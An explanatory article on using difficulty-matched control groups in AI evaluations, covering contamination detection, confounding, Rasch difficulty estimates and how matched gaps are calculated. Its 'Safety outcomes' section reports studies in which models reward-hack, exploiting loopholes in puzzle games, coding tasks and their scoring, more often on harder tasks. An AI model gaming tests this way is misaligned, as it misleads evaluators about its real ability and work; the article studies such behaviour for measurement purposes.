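# Difficulty-matched control groups in evaluations of AI models

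## Why a difference in pass rates may only reflect difficulty

A difficulty-matched control group is a set of test questions, or of a model's recorded attempts at them, that researchers choose to be as hard as the set they want to study. They need one when two sets have different pass rates and one set may simply have been easier. Medical researchers similarly compare patients of the same age before crediting a drug with a better recovery rate. In evaluations of AI models, for example, researchers can use a difficulty-matched control group to test whether a model does better on questions it may already have seen in training.

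Developers train language models on text from the web, where many published tests also appear, often with their answers. A model that has stored an answer can reproduce it without being able to work it out, and its score then overstates its ability. When test material leaks into training data, researchers call it contamination.

An *item* is one problem or prompt in an evaluation. A *completion* is one recorded attempt by a model at an item, including its reasoning and actions if the evaluators record them. The *outcome* is the yes-or-no result that the evaluators count, such as a correct answer or an unsafe action, and the *pass rate* is the share of items or completions that meet a stated criterion of correctness or safety. To look for memorization, evaluators flag the items that show signs of having been in the training data. The flagged items are the *study group* and the unflagged items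 are the *control group*. If the model has memorized answers, its pass rate should be higher in the study group, but a higher pass rate there can also have other causes.

### A large gap without any memorization

In an invented example, a model attempts each of 500 test items once, and the evaluators flag 60 of them. The model answers 44 of the 60 flagged items correctly (73.3%) and 209 of the other 440 (47.5%). The *raw gap*, meaning the difference in pass rate before any matching, is 25.8 percentage points. That is about four times its standard error, so an ordinary significance test would rule out chance, and the evaluators might naturally report that the model had memorized part of the test.

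Now suppose the evaluators sort the items into three *difficulty bins*, ranges of difficulty whose members they treat as equally hard. (They might score difficulty by how often other models fail an item.)

| Difficulty bin | Pass rate, both groups | Flagged items | Flagged, correct | Unflagged items | Unflagged, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 40 | 36 | 110 | 99 |
| Medium | 60% | 10 | 6 | 110 | 66 |
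| Hard | 20% | 10 | 2 | 220 | 44 |
| All | | 60 | 44 (73.3%) | 440 | 209 (47.5%) |

Inside each bin the two groups have the same pass rate, so the flag makes no difference to how the model does. The whole 25.8-point gap comes from the mix of easy and hard items in each group. Two-thirds of the flagged items are easy, compared with a quarter of the unflagged ones, and a sixth of the flagged items are hard, compared with half of the unflagged ones. A bigger test would not help, because ten times as many items in the same proportions would produce the same raw gap and make it look even more convincing.

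Flagged items may tend to be easier than unflagged ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on measuring AI capabilities, argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard items in controlled settings and those items circulate less. This is plausible as a general tendency, though any particular benchmark could show the opposite pattern.

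In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers flagged test items that shared a run of about thirteen words with the training text. They then compared the model's score on the remaining "clean" items with its score on the full test. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they flagged 29% of the items, and the clean score was 3 points lower than the full score. This means the model scored about 10 points higher on the flagged items than on the clean ones. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the flagged items were simply easier. They said they could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk.

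On the word-scrambling tasks, the overlap search had mostly caught trivial cases such as "kayak", which reads the same in reverse. Removing them made the test harder, which produced a false sign of contamination.

### Confounding, and what a matched control group is for

Statisticians call this kind of mixing confounding. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) recounts that a confounder was traditionally understood as a variable that precedes the exposure, is associated with it, and is also associated with the outcome among subjects with the same exposure. In the 500-item test, the exposure is having been in the training data, with the flag as a proxy, and the outcome is a correct answer. Difficulty fits this description. Flagged items are more often easy, and within either group the model passes 90% of easy items and 20% of hard ones.

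VanderWeele and Shpitser point out that the traditional idea of a confounder is too loose, because controlling for some variables that fit it adds bias. Under their definition, a variable is a confounder if it belongs to at least one set of variables that makes the comparison fair when held fixed, and from which none can be dropped without making the comparison unfair. The invented test is the simplest case, because holding difficulty alone fixed makes the comparison fair and holding nothing fixed does not.

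A confounder must precede the exposure, so in an evaluation the difficulty score must not reflect anything the model learned from the item. If evaluators scored difficulty by the tested model's own answers, an item the model had memorized would count as easy, and comparing it with other "easy" items would remove the effect they were looking for.

A researcher uses a matched control group to check whether the flagged items still have a higher pass rate when compared with items of equal difficulty. In the example they do not, so the 25.8-point gap is not evidence of memorization. If a gap had remained within the bins, measured difficulty could not have explained it, but some other difference between the groups might have.

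The closest match for an item is a reworded copy of itself. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each item's original wording with a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while a model that memorized the published text should do better on the original. This design also avoids a confound in comparisons between models. Researchers seldom know which models saw a test, so they tend to infer this from whether a model's training data ends after the test's release, but models with later data are usually also more capable. The design assumes that the paraphrase is no harder than the original, and it would miss a model that had trained on reworded copies.

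The same problem can affect methods that examine the model's internals instead of its answers. One such method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish suspect items from items the model cannot have seen. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) warns that when the probe reads activations computed over the question and its correct answer together, it can detect how well the model handles the item. Even a slight difference in difficulty between the two sets then lets the probe separate them, and the analyst mistakes this separation for evidence of contamination.

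### The same error can hide a real difference

Suppose instead that memorization does help, and adds 10 points to the pass rate in every bin, so the model passes 100% of flagged easy items, 70% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones. This time the flagged items are mostly hard, with 10 easy, 10 medium and 40 hard. The model gets 10, 7 and 12 of them right, or 29 of 60 (48.3%). The control group's pass rate is still 47.5%. The raw gap is 0.8 points, and an evaluator who looked only at the totals would report that contamination had almost no effect.

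If the ten medium items were also hard, the model would pass 25 of the 60 flagged items, or 41.7%. The flagged group's pass rate would then be almost 6 points below the control group's overall, even though it would be 10 points higher in both bins that contain flagged items. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

The GPT-3 researchers recognized that memorization could have inflated scores in their own analysis without showing up in the comparison, if the clean subsets were easier by enough to cancel the effect. They thought this unlikely because the clean and full scores were close on so many benchmarks, and it would be a strange coincidence for the two effects to cancel exactly each time. They also saw no noticeable difference in the pattern for small models, which are unlikely to memorize. This argument is reasonable for the benchmarks as a whole, but it provides little support for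 a conclusion about any one of them.

### A study of harder image tests, from 2023

Difficulty also distorts comparisons that don't involve leaked answers. Benchmark builders often renew a test by adding items that earlier systems got wrong, and scores then fall. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) examines what such a fall means and calls the bias "adversarial benchmark contamination". Here "contamination" means that choosing items by the failures of earlier systems has made the test unrepresentative of the original problem, not that test items got into the training data.

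Their starting point is that an overall accuracy is a weighted average:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_h p(h)\,R(h)$$

Here $h$ is a level of difficulty, $p(h)$ is the share of the test's items at that level, and $R(h)$ is the system's accuracy on those items. In the 500-item example, the sum is $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.9)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.6)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.2)=0.733$ for the flagged group and $\tfrac{1}{4}(0.9)+\tfrac{1}{4}(0.6)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)=0.475$ for the unflagged group. $R(h)$ is the same for both groups, so the sums differ only because $p(h)$ does.

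The experiments used small image classifiers that were already dated in 2023. One dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains tiny colour pictures in ten classes. The researchers scored each picture's difficulty by its average error across earlier systems (156 for CIFAR-10, according to their appendix, *Further Details on Examining Adversarial Evaluation*) and sorted the pictures into five bins. They then built a harder dataset by combining an ordinary sample with an equal number of the hardest held-out pictures.

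The paper opens with two accuracies on CIFAR-10, 77% and 69%, from two networks of the same design. One was trained and tested on the original sample, and the other was trained and tested on the harder dataset. The 8-point difference therefore combines the effects of changing the training and changing the test. To separate them, the researchers also tested the network from the harder dataset on the original pictures.

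| Type of network (CIFAR-10) | Trained and tested on original | Trained and tested on harder set | Trained on harder set, tested on original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 77.11% | 69.05% | 76.69% |
| Fully connected | 43.24% | 26.60% | 33.84% |

Almost all of the convolutional network's drop in accuracy was due to difficulty. When tested on the original pictures, the network trained on the harder set was only 0.42 points behind, well within the variation between repeated runs. It did better in the two hardest bins and mostly worse in the easier ones. The fully connected network, a simpler design, lost 16.6 points of accuracy. On the original pictures, 7.2 points of that drop disappeared and 9.4 remained, so more than half of it was a real loss. This difference between the two networks would not be visible from the headline figures alone.

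Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also showed that the correction can be made by calculation alone. They took the convolutional network's accuracy in each bin of the harder test, weighted it by the original mix of difficulties, and got 76.42%, close to the measured 76.69%. This works only if the items within a bin are of the same kind in both tests, because equally hard items are not always interchangeable. The researchers broke that condition when they forced the hard half to contain equal numbers from every class. On a dataset of clothing pictures, the calculation then gave 78.75% for the fully connected network, while the measured figure was 74.97%.

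### Safety outcomes

Difficulty can also affect outcomes other than correctness, such as how often a model cheats on a task, defers to a person or gives up. A model has little reason to cheat on a problem that it can solve, and probably little reason to defer or give up either.

Suppose a model cheats in 2% of its completions on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, whether or not it remarks that the task looks artificial. If 80% of the completions with such a remark come from hard tasks, compared with 20% of those without one, researchers will find a cheating rate of 8.4% with the remark and 3.6% without it. The rates differ only because the remark is more common on hard tasks.

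The best evidence that difficulty itself matters comes from experiments that vary it within one task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Five models played three puzzle games, all of which had deliberate loopholes, at five levels of difficulty each. In Wordle, for instance, harder levels allowed fewer guesses. For most models and games, the rate of hacking rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten attempts, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single rate.

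*SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found a similar pattern with larger tasks. The worst reward hacking, measured at the 90th percentile, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The paper attributes this more to the number of pieces that have to work together than to the difficulty of any single piece, so evaluators who match on difficulty may need to consider length separately.

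Greater difficulty can also lower the rate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that had learned to cheat during training cheated less often on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval set, and attributes this to cheating being harder on harder problems. This comparison is weaker than the one with puzzle games, because the two sets of problems differ in more than difficulty and the rate counts only attempts that passed the visible tests. Still, it means evaluators cannot assume which way a difference in difficulty will bias a safety comparison.

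A fixed set of tasks becomes easier as models improve, which also complicates comparisons between successive models. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward-hacking benchmark built on programming problems, found that hacking generally declined as models solved more of the problems. The paper does not rule out that newer models would hack as often as earlier ones did if the tasks were harder.

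## How the difficulty of an item is measured

The 500-item example treated each item's difficulty as known. In practice, evaluators have to estimate it, and the estimate depends on whose attempts or judgements they use. An item that most people fail may be easy for a language model, and the reverse also happens. Two teams who match the same groups on different measures of difficulty can therefore find different gaps between them.

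### People's results and ratings

One measure is the share of people who solve an item. It records actual performance, but it describes only the people who took the test, and many benchmarks have no human results. Competition mathematics is an exception. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) collects 360 problems and the competitors' scores from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates.

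Evaluators can also use the time a person needs to finish an item. Time can separate two items that everyone solves. But a long item may be tedious rather than difficult, and people who give up leave no completion time, so an average over those who finished makes the hardest items look easier than they are. Timing people is also expensive. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, which measures how well models solve maths problems without writing out any reasoning, instead used the AI model Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long the median entrant in an American school contest would take. Its author thought these estimates were roughly reasonable but said that real human times would be better.

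Expert ratings of difficulty take less work to collect. HARP and Omni-MATH, two collections of contest problems, base their difficulty levels on a ten-point scale from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Experts there created the scale to compare contests, so a problem's level may reflect the contest it came from more than the problem itself.

A rating can also come from the item's text. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes an automated method that rates items on 18 rubrics, each for a different kind of demand, and uses the ratings to predict how models will do on new items. Such ratings describe what an item requires, so they don't change when a model has memorized the answer. They may not transfer well between benchmarks, though. Helzerman and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the experts'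 levels from a problem and its solution. On the benchmark it was trained on, it chose the exact level for 42–57% of problems and was within one level for about 90%. On the other benchmark, it chose the exact level for only 29–37%.

### Reference models and the Rasch model

Evaluators often have results from other AI models, and a public leaderboard may hold thousands. The share of these *reference models* that solve an item measures more directly how hard it is for AI models. But a plain solve rate is misleading when different models attempted different items. If half of a strong group solved one item and half of a weak group solved another, the first item is harder.

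The Rasch model, a formula that the statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, corrects for this. It gives each AI model an ability and each item a difficulty, both on the same scale:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}))}$$

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7.

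Analysts can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they estimate both from the table of right and wrong answers by finding the values that make that table most probable. They can start from a guess and alternate between two steps. First they hold the abilities fixed and adjust each item's difficulty until the formula predicts as many correct answers to it as the models gave. Then they hold the difficulties fixed and adjust each model's ability until its predicted number of correct answers equals its actual number. The predictions for the items are now slightly off again, so they repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

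In a small invented case, two models attempt two items many times each.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 88% | 73% |
| Weaker model | 73% | 50% |

By the formula, the stronger model's ability is 2 units above the difficulty of A and 1 unit above that of B. The weaker model's ability is 1 unit above the difficulty of A and equal to that of B. So the stronger model is one unit more able than the weaker one, and B is one unit harder than A. The table determines only these differences, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point. If they set the average difficulty to zero, A has difficulty −0.5 and B 0.5, and the two models have abilities of 1.5 and 0.5. Real results never fit the formula exactly, so the estimates are a compromise among them.

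When every model attempts every item once, sorting the items by Rasch difficulty gives the same order as sorting them by solve rate, so the easiest tenth is the same either way. Rasch difficulty is mainly useful when some models haven't attempted every item. An analyst can't estimate it for an item that every model solved or every model failed without assuming something about how extreme difficulties are likely to be.

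*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch model to six datasets, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. Each dataset had results from more than 4,300 models, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had results from 5,870. The researchers sorted each dataset by difficulty into ten bins of equal size, then tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used in the fit. Accuracy fell consistently as the bins got harder. This suggests the difficulty scores carry over to other models, although average accuracy could fall steadily even if some items were in the wrong bin.

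### Nocot-bench, an example from 2026

*nocot-bench* (Nanda, 2026) measures how well models solve problems when they cannot write out their reasoning first. Its items form 76 difficulty rungs in 19 domains, such as arithmetic, sudoku and finding the shortest path through a network. A rung is a group of items within one domain that share a single difficulty estimate, so it resembles a difficulty bin that the builder defined before fitting anything.

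Some answers are easy to guess, so the benchmark adds a chance floor $c$ to the Rasch formula:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}))}$$

The floor is the score a model would get by always giving the rung's most common answer. In the "chain" domain, which asks for the result of a string of conditional arithmetic steps, the floor on the most difficult standard rung is 28.6%. A model whose ability equals that rung's difficulty should therefore score about 64%, halfway between the floor and 100%. If the fit left out the floor, lucky guesses would count as ability and the rung's estimated difficulty would be too low.

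Every model attempts 64 of the rungs, and Nanda defined zero difficulty as the average difficulty of those 64. Only the top 35 models attempted the other 12. Nanda had tested 24 candidates for these harder rungs and dropped those on which fewer than two models scored significantly above the floor.

The benchmark estimates a new model's ability using fixed item difficulties. Refitting the scale would change every earlier model's score even though no model's ability had changed. When Nanda refit the scale in September 2026, every difficulty and ability estimate changed, and no conversion exists between the old and new numbers. Evaluators who sort items into bins should therefore take all difficulty scores from the same fit.

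### When the results under study also set the difficulty

The tested model's own pass rate on an item is the most direct measure of how hard the item is for that model, though an estimate from a few attempts has a large random error. This measure can be a good choice when the evaluation measures something other than correctness. For instance, evaluators studying whether a model defers to a user's wrong answer could score each item by how often the model gets it right when the user suggests no answer.

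When the outcome is correctness, measuring difficulty by the model's own results is circular. Suppose a test has 100 equally hard items, and the model can solve 20% of such items without having memorized them. It has memorized 30 items and gets all of them right, and it also gets 14 of the other 70 right. Memorization therefore raises the pass rate by 80 percentage points, from 20% to 100%. The evaluators then label the items the model solved "easy" and the rest "hard". The easy bin contains the 30 memorized items and 14 unmemorized ones, all correct. The hard bin contains only unmemorized items, so it allows no comparison. In the easy bin, memorized and unmemorized items both have a pass rate of 100%, so the matched gap is zero. Using half of the attempts to score difficulty and the other half for the comparison would not solve this, because the model would get the memorized items right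 in both halves.

A milder version of the problem occurs when the tested model is one of several reference models. With ten reference models, its own answer moves an item's solve rate by 10 percentage points. Memorized items then look easier than they are, and the matched gap shrinks. With 5,870 models, a single answer moves the solve rate by less than 0.02 percentage points, which is negligible.

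To keep a model's own results from affecting the difficulty scores used to evaluate it, evaluators usually use leave-one-model-out scoring. They estimate each item's difficulty from the results of every model except the one under test. If they test ten models, each model gets its own set of difficulty scores, based on the other nine. They should probably leave out close relatives too, since two fine-tuned versions of the same base model were trained on much of the same text.

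Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, used a stricter separation of this kind to test how well coding agents find and repair security flaws. In one experiment, they estimated the item difficulties from six models and fixed those estimates before evaluating three other models. Each model ran in two harnesses (the software through which it edits files and runs commands), and they kept both versions of a model on the same side of the split.

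Leaving out the tested model doesn't help if the reference models share the contamination that the evaluators are looking for. Suppose every model would solve 50% of the leaked items without the leak and solves 70% with it. The evaluators will match the leaked items with unleaked ones that 70% of the reference models solve, and the tested model will probably solve about 70% of those too. The gap between the two sets is then about zero, even though the leak raised the tested model's score on the leaked items by 20 percentage points. Reference models that finished training before the test's release would avoid this problem, but they are usually weaker and may fail nearly all the harder items, which leaves no way to rank those items by difficulty. Human results also avoid it, but they are useful only if the same items are hard for people and models.

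### Do people and models find the same items hard?

The measures of difficulty that evaluators usually have mostly don't agree with Rasch difficulties, which are estimated from responses to the items. Kordi and colleagues compared their Rasch difficulties with school grade, expert ratings and the kind of thinking an item requires, where a dataset had such labels, and with features such as answer length. The highest correlations, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Neither measure worked reliably in other datasets. The correlation with the number of steps was −0.08 in MATH, and the correlation with answer length was −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

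These are labels and features of the text, and the comparison did not include how often people solved the items, so the labels might also be a poor guide to what people find hard. The Putnam results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Helzerman and colleagues found that the experts' difficulty levels were a good guide to the human competitors' scores, with a correlation of 0.80, but the accuracy of six language models stayed roughly the same across the three levels.

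The Putnam result warrants some caution. Several of the six models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and none was close to the best available in 2026. If they failed most Putnam problems at every level, their accuracy had little room to fall as the problems got harder. The automatic grader also agreed with human graders only 86% of the time, which would make any pattern harder to detect. On HARP and Omni-MATH, which cover a wider range of difficulty, the experts' levels correlated moderately (about 0.35 to 0.40) with measures taken from the models' solutions.

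Matching on a difficulty label doesn't control for difficulty if the label is unrelated to what the model finds hard. Each bin will contain roughly the same mix of hard and easy items as the whole group, so the matched gap will be about the same as the raw gap, and the evaluators may wrongly believe they have ruled out difficulty. For this reason, results from reference models are usually the better choice, with human results as a check when the reference models may have seen the items.

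### Difficulty set by construction

Builders who generate their own items can set the difficulty in advance. *The NCRI domains*, a guide to nocot-bench, explains that the chain items get harder only because they have more steps. Their fitted difficulty is 0.34 for two or three steps, 4.83 for six to eight, and 5.33 for twelve. Builders can also generate items that no model has seen, which makes shared contamination less of a concern.

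However, adding operations to an arithmetic expression doesn't always make it harder. The fitted difficulty rises from −3.32 for expressions with one or two operations to 3.68 for those with eight to twelve, then falls to 2.84 for sixteen operations and 3.21 for twenty-six. These levels have only 12 to 20 items each, so the reversal may be noise. Still, an evaluator who matched on the number of operations alone would treat the longest expressions as much harder than the fit suggests.

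To test their control of difficulty, Luo and colleagues built 30 triplets of repair tasks, each with an easy, a medium and a hard task. The tasks in a triplet had the same type of security flaw and the same software specification, but differed in settings that controlled difficulty, such as the size of the program and the number of flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of the 90 tasks five times, for a total of 450 runs.

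| Intended difficulty | Pass rate | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 44.0% | 78.6 |
| Medium | 27.3% | 67.3 |
| Hard | 13.3% | 55.8 |

When the researchers changed one group of settings at a time, the settings for the flaws lowered the pass rate the most, by 13.3 points. The settings for the tests lowered it by 10.0 points and those for program size by 8.0.

The averages are in the intended order, but only 22 of the 30 triplets (73.3%) are. With five attempts per task, some of the other eight may be out of order by chance. The experiment used one model in one harness, and different settings might be hard for another model. The levels are also relative to each triplet, so a "hard" task about one kind of flaw may be easier than an "easy" task about another. Two groups of tasks with the same label are therefore not necessarily equally difficult.

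### Why equal difficulty is not enough

Items of the same difficulty can differ in *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. An item with a confusing question may have low discrimination, because able models also get it wrong fairly often. The Rasch model assumes that all items have the same discrimination. A common extension, which Luo and colleagues used for SecProbe, adds a discrimination $a$ for each item:

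$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}))}$$

Take two sets of items that all have difficulty 0, with discrimination 1 in one set and 2 in the other.

| Ability of the tested model | Discrimination 1 | Discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |

Suppose the flagged items have discrimination 2, the unflagged items have discrimination 1, and the reference models have abilities spread evenly around 0. The reference models solve half of each set, so the evaluators consider the two sets equally hard. A stronger model with ability 1 then scores 15 points higher on the flagged items than on the unflagged ones, although it has memorized nothing, and a weaker model with ability −1 scores 15 points lower. If the weaker model is an old one and the stronger model is a new one, it looks to the evaluators as if the new model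 had trained on the test.

The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman described this problem in schizophrenia research in a 1973 *Psychological Bulletin* article, *Problems in the measurement of cognitive deficit*. Patients tended to do worse than other people on almost every task, so researchers looked for specific impairments by finding tasks on which patients did especially badly. The Chapmans argued that artifacts made the findings of most such studies hard to interpret. Even patients who are equally impaired at everything will fall further behind on a test that separates more able from less able people more sharply. Suppose healthy subjects have ability 0 and patients have ability −1 in the table above. Healthy subjects score 50% on both sets, while patients score 23 points lower on the first set and 38 points lower on the second. A researcher could easily mistake the difference between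 these gaps for a specific deficit.

Chapman and Chapman (1984) looked back on this work in *This Week's Citation Classic*. They recalled that contradictory findings in the field had puzzled them, and that seminar discussions had led them to suspect some of their own results as well. They reported that surprisingly many published findings turned out to be artifacts of this kind.

Their 1973 article recommended matching tasks on reliability (how consistently a test measures people), the shape of the score distribution, and the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of item difficulty. They wanted researchers to match tasks using only healthy subjects' results. Like leave-one-model-out scoring, this keeps the results of the group under study out of the measure used for matching.

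Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, raised the same objection to comparisons between groups in general. Measuring how well a test discriminates is also difficult, and a later simulation study, *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power*, examined the weaknesses of a measure that the Chapmans had suggested. Green, Horan and Sugar (2012), in *Has the Generalized Deficit Become the Generalized Criticism?*, complained that schizophrenia researchers often raised the objection indiscriminately, even where it did not apply.

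To estimate discrimination well along with difficulty, evaluators need results from many models with a wide range of abilities. Discrimination may hardly matter for ranking models. When Luo and colleagues replaced their formula with the Rasch model, the two rankings of agents had a correlation of 0.96, but only 16 of the next 20 tasks selected were the same. A matched comparison depends on the individual items, so agreement between rankings is not enough to show that the match is fair. A simpler precaution is to use reference models whose abilities are close to that of the tested model. In the example, a model with ability 0.2 would score only 5 points higher on the flagged items, compared with 15 for a model with ability 1.

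## How a matched comparison is built and calculated

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have used matched comparisons since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly where they could not assign people to groups at random. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, divides the work into a design stage and an analysis stage. In the design stage, researchers decide which members of the two groups to compare, using only background information. They look at outcomes only in the analysis stage. In an evaluation, the background information is each item's difficulty, and the procedure has six steps:

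1. Fix every item's difficulty score without using the tested model's results, for instance by leave-one-model-out scoring.
2. Choose the edges of the difficulty bins.
3. Check the *overlap*, which is the range of difficulty in which both groups have members, and set aside the items outside it.
4. Compare the two groups' pass rates within each bin.
5. Average the gaps from all the bins. The result is the *matched gap*.
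6. Report how many items the comparison dropped, from which group, and how hard they were.

### Decisions to make before seeing the results

Moving a bin edge can change the matched gap, so evaluators who can see the gap while choosing the edges may, even unintentionally, settle on ones that give the answer they hoped for. In *Using Propensity Scores to Help Design Observational Studies*, Rubin (2001) designed a study of smoking for use in lawsuits against the tobacco industry and kept all health outcomes out of the design stage for this reason. AI evaluators often have the tested model's results before they consider matching, so they need to set those results aside until they have chosen the bin edges.

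Evaluators can still try several sets of bin edges, as long as they judge each set only by how similar it makes the two groups' difficulty. They commonly measure this by dividing the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation in the study group. If easy, medium and hard count as 1, 2 and 3 in the 500-item example, the flagged items average 1.5 and the unflagged items 2.25, a large difference of about one standard deviation. Stuart reports a rule of thumb that the difference should be below 0.25 before anyone trusts a regression to remove the rest. Stuart also warns against using a significance test for this check, because discarding controls at random makes any difference less significant without making the groups more alike.

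Dropping items that fail the overlap check can change what the study measures. Evaluators studying the flagged items can leave out unflagged items that are harder than every flagged one without losing anything important. But if they drop flagged items, the result describes only the flagged items that remain. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* mentions a study that sorted schools into seven strata and dropped the lowest because the comparison group had no matches there, so its result did not cover those schools.

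### The 500-item example with a real effect

In the first version of the example, the flag made no difference within any bin. Suppose now that the model has memorized some of the flagged items and gets 51 of the 60 right instead of 44, while the unflagged results stay the same.

| Difficulty bin | Flagged, correct | Unflagged, correct | Gap (points) | Share of flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
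| Easy | 38 of 40 (95%) | 99 of 110 (90%) | 5 | 2/3 |
| Medium | 8 of 10 (80%) | 66 of 110 (60%) | 20 | 1/6 |
| Hard | 5 of 10 (50%) | 44 of 220 (20%) | 30 | 1/6 |
| All | 51 of 60 (85%) | 209 of 440 (47.5%) | 37.5 | |

The matched gap is a weighted average of the gaps in the bins:

$$\text{matched gap} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,(p_j - q_j)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of flagged items in bin $j$, $n$ is the number of flagged items in all the bins, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the pass rates of the flagged and unflagged items in bin $j$. In the example this gives $\tfrac{2}{3}(5)+\tfrac{1}{6}(20)+\tfrac{1}{6}(30)=11.7$ points.

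Evaluators can get the same answer by reweighting the controls. They count each unflagged easy item as 40/110 of an item, each medium one as 10/110 and each hard one as 10/220. The 440 controls then add up to 60 items with the same mix of difficulties as the flagged group, and the correctly answered ones add up to 44 (36 easy, 6 medium and 2 hard). The reweighted pass rate is 73.3%, which is 11.7 points below the flagged group's 85%. The remaining 25.8 points of the raw gap come from the difference in difficulty between the two groups, as the whole gap did in the first version.

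The standard error combines the uncertainty of every pass rate, where $m_j$ is the number of unflagged items in bin $j$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{n_j}{n}\right)^2\left[\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n_j}+\frac{q_j(1-q_j)}{m_j}\right]}$$

The easy bin contributes 0.00089 to the sum, the medium bin 0.00051 and the hard bin 0.00071, for a total of 0.00211. The standard error is the square root of this total, 0.046, or 4.6 points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the matched gap, from 2.7 to 20.7 points.

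This interval assumes normally distributed errors, which is a rough approximation when two of the bins have only ten flagged items. If the model had got all ten hard flagged items right, the formula would assign no uncertainty to their 100% pass rate. The conclusion also depends on very few answers. If the model had got three of those hard items right instead of five, the matched gap would be 8.3 points and the interval would include zero.

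A permutation test avoids the normal approximation. The evaluators shuffle the flags among the items within each bin many times and count how many flagged items are correct after each shuffle. In the example, the shuffles would give 44.8 correct flagged items on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so the actual count of 51 would be unusual if the flag made no difference.

### Drawing one control for each study item

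Instead of reweighting all 440 controls, evaluators can draw 40 easy, 10 medium and 10 hard ones at random and discard the rest. The 60 controls then have the right mix of difficulties, so evaluators can compare the two pass rates directly. On average this also gives a matched gap of 11.7 points, but it is less precise, because the gap from a second draw of the same 440 items could easily differ from the first by several points.

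Evaluators can also pair each flagged item with the unflagged item whose score is closest, instead of using bins. They usually set a maximum distance, called a caliper, because the closest control may still be much easier or harder. Pairing each flagged item with several controls reduces random error, though the extra controls are usually worse matches.

Selecting a subset of the available controls makes most sense when outcomes are expensive to collect. *Propensity Score Methods for Bias Reduction* (D'Agostino, 1998) describes a study of children born after their due date. The investigators had birth records for 749 such babies and 9,241 babies born at term, but could not afford to follow them all up. They selected one term baby for each of the 749, matching on more than ten characteristics. Matching reduced the difference between the two groups' average birthweights (on a logarithmic scale)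 from 60% of a standard deviation to about 4%. Someone evaluating an AI model might do the same if people have to grade every completion, but there is little reason to discard controls when a script has already graded everything.

### Regression on difficulty

A regression estimates how the pass rate changes with difficulty and what difference the flag makes at a given difficulty. *Assignment to Treatment Group on the Basis of a Covariate* (Rubin, 1977) sets out the general method. The analyst estimates each group's average outcome at each value of the background variable, then averages the difference between the groups over the values found in the population of interest. If the two relationships are parallel straight lines, the difference is the same at every value, and a regression with a single term for the group is enough.

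The lines are not parallel in the 500-item example, because the gap grows from 5 points on easy items to 30 on hard ones. An ordinary linear regression with a term for each bin and one for the flag averages the three gaps into a single estimate of 12.8 points, with the most weight on bins that have many items from both groups. The estimate is close to 11.7 here, but it is not the average gap for either the flagged items or the whole test. To get the average for the flagged items, the evaluators would have to let the gap vary with difficulty and then average it over those items.

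A regression gives an answer even when the groups don't overlap. Rubin's 2001 article quotes an example from the statistician William Cochran, in which private-school parents earn $10,000–12,000 and public-school parents earn $4,000–6,000. A regression would compare the two groups of pupils at a parental income of $8,000, although no parents in either group earn close to that amount. Sorting the pupils into income bins would show that no bin contained both groups.

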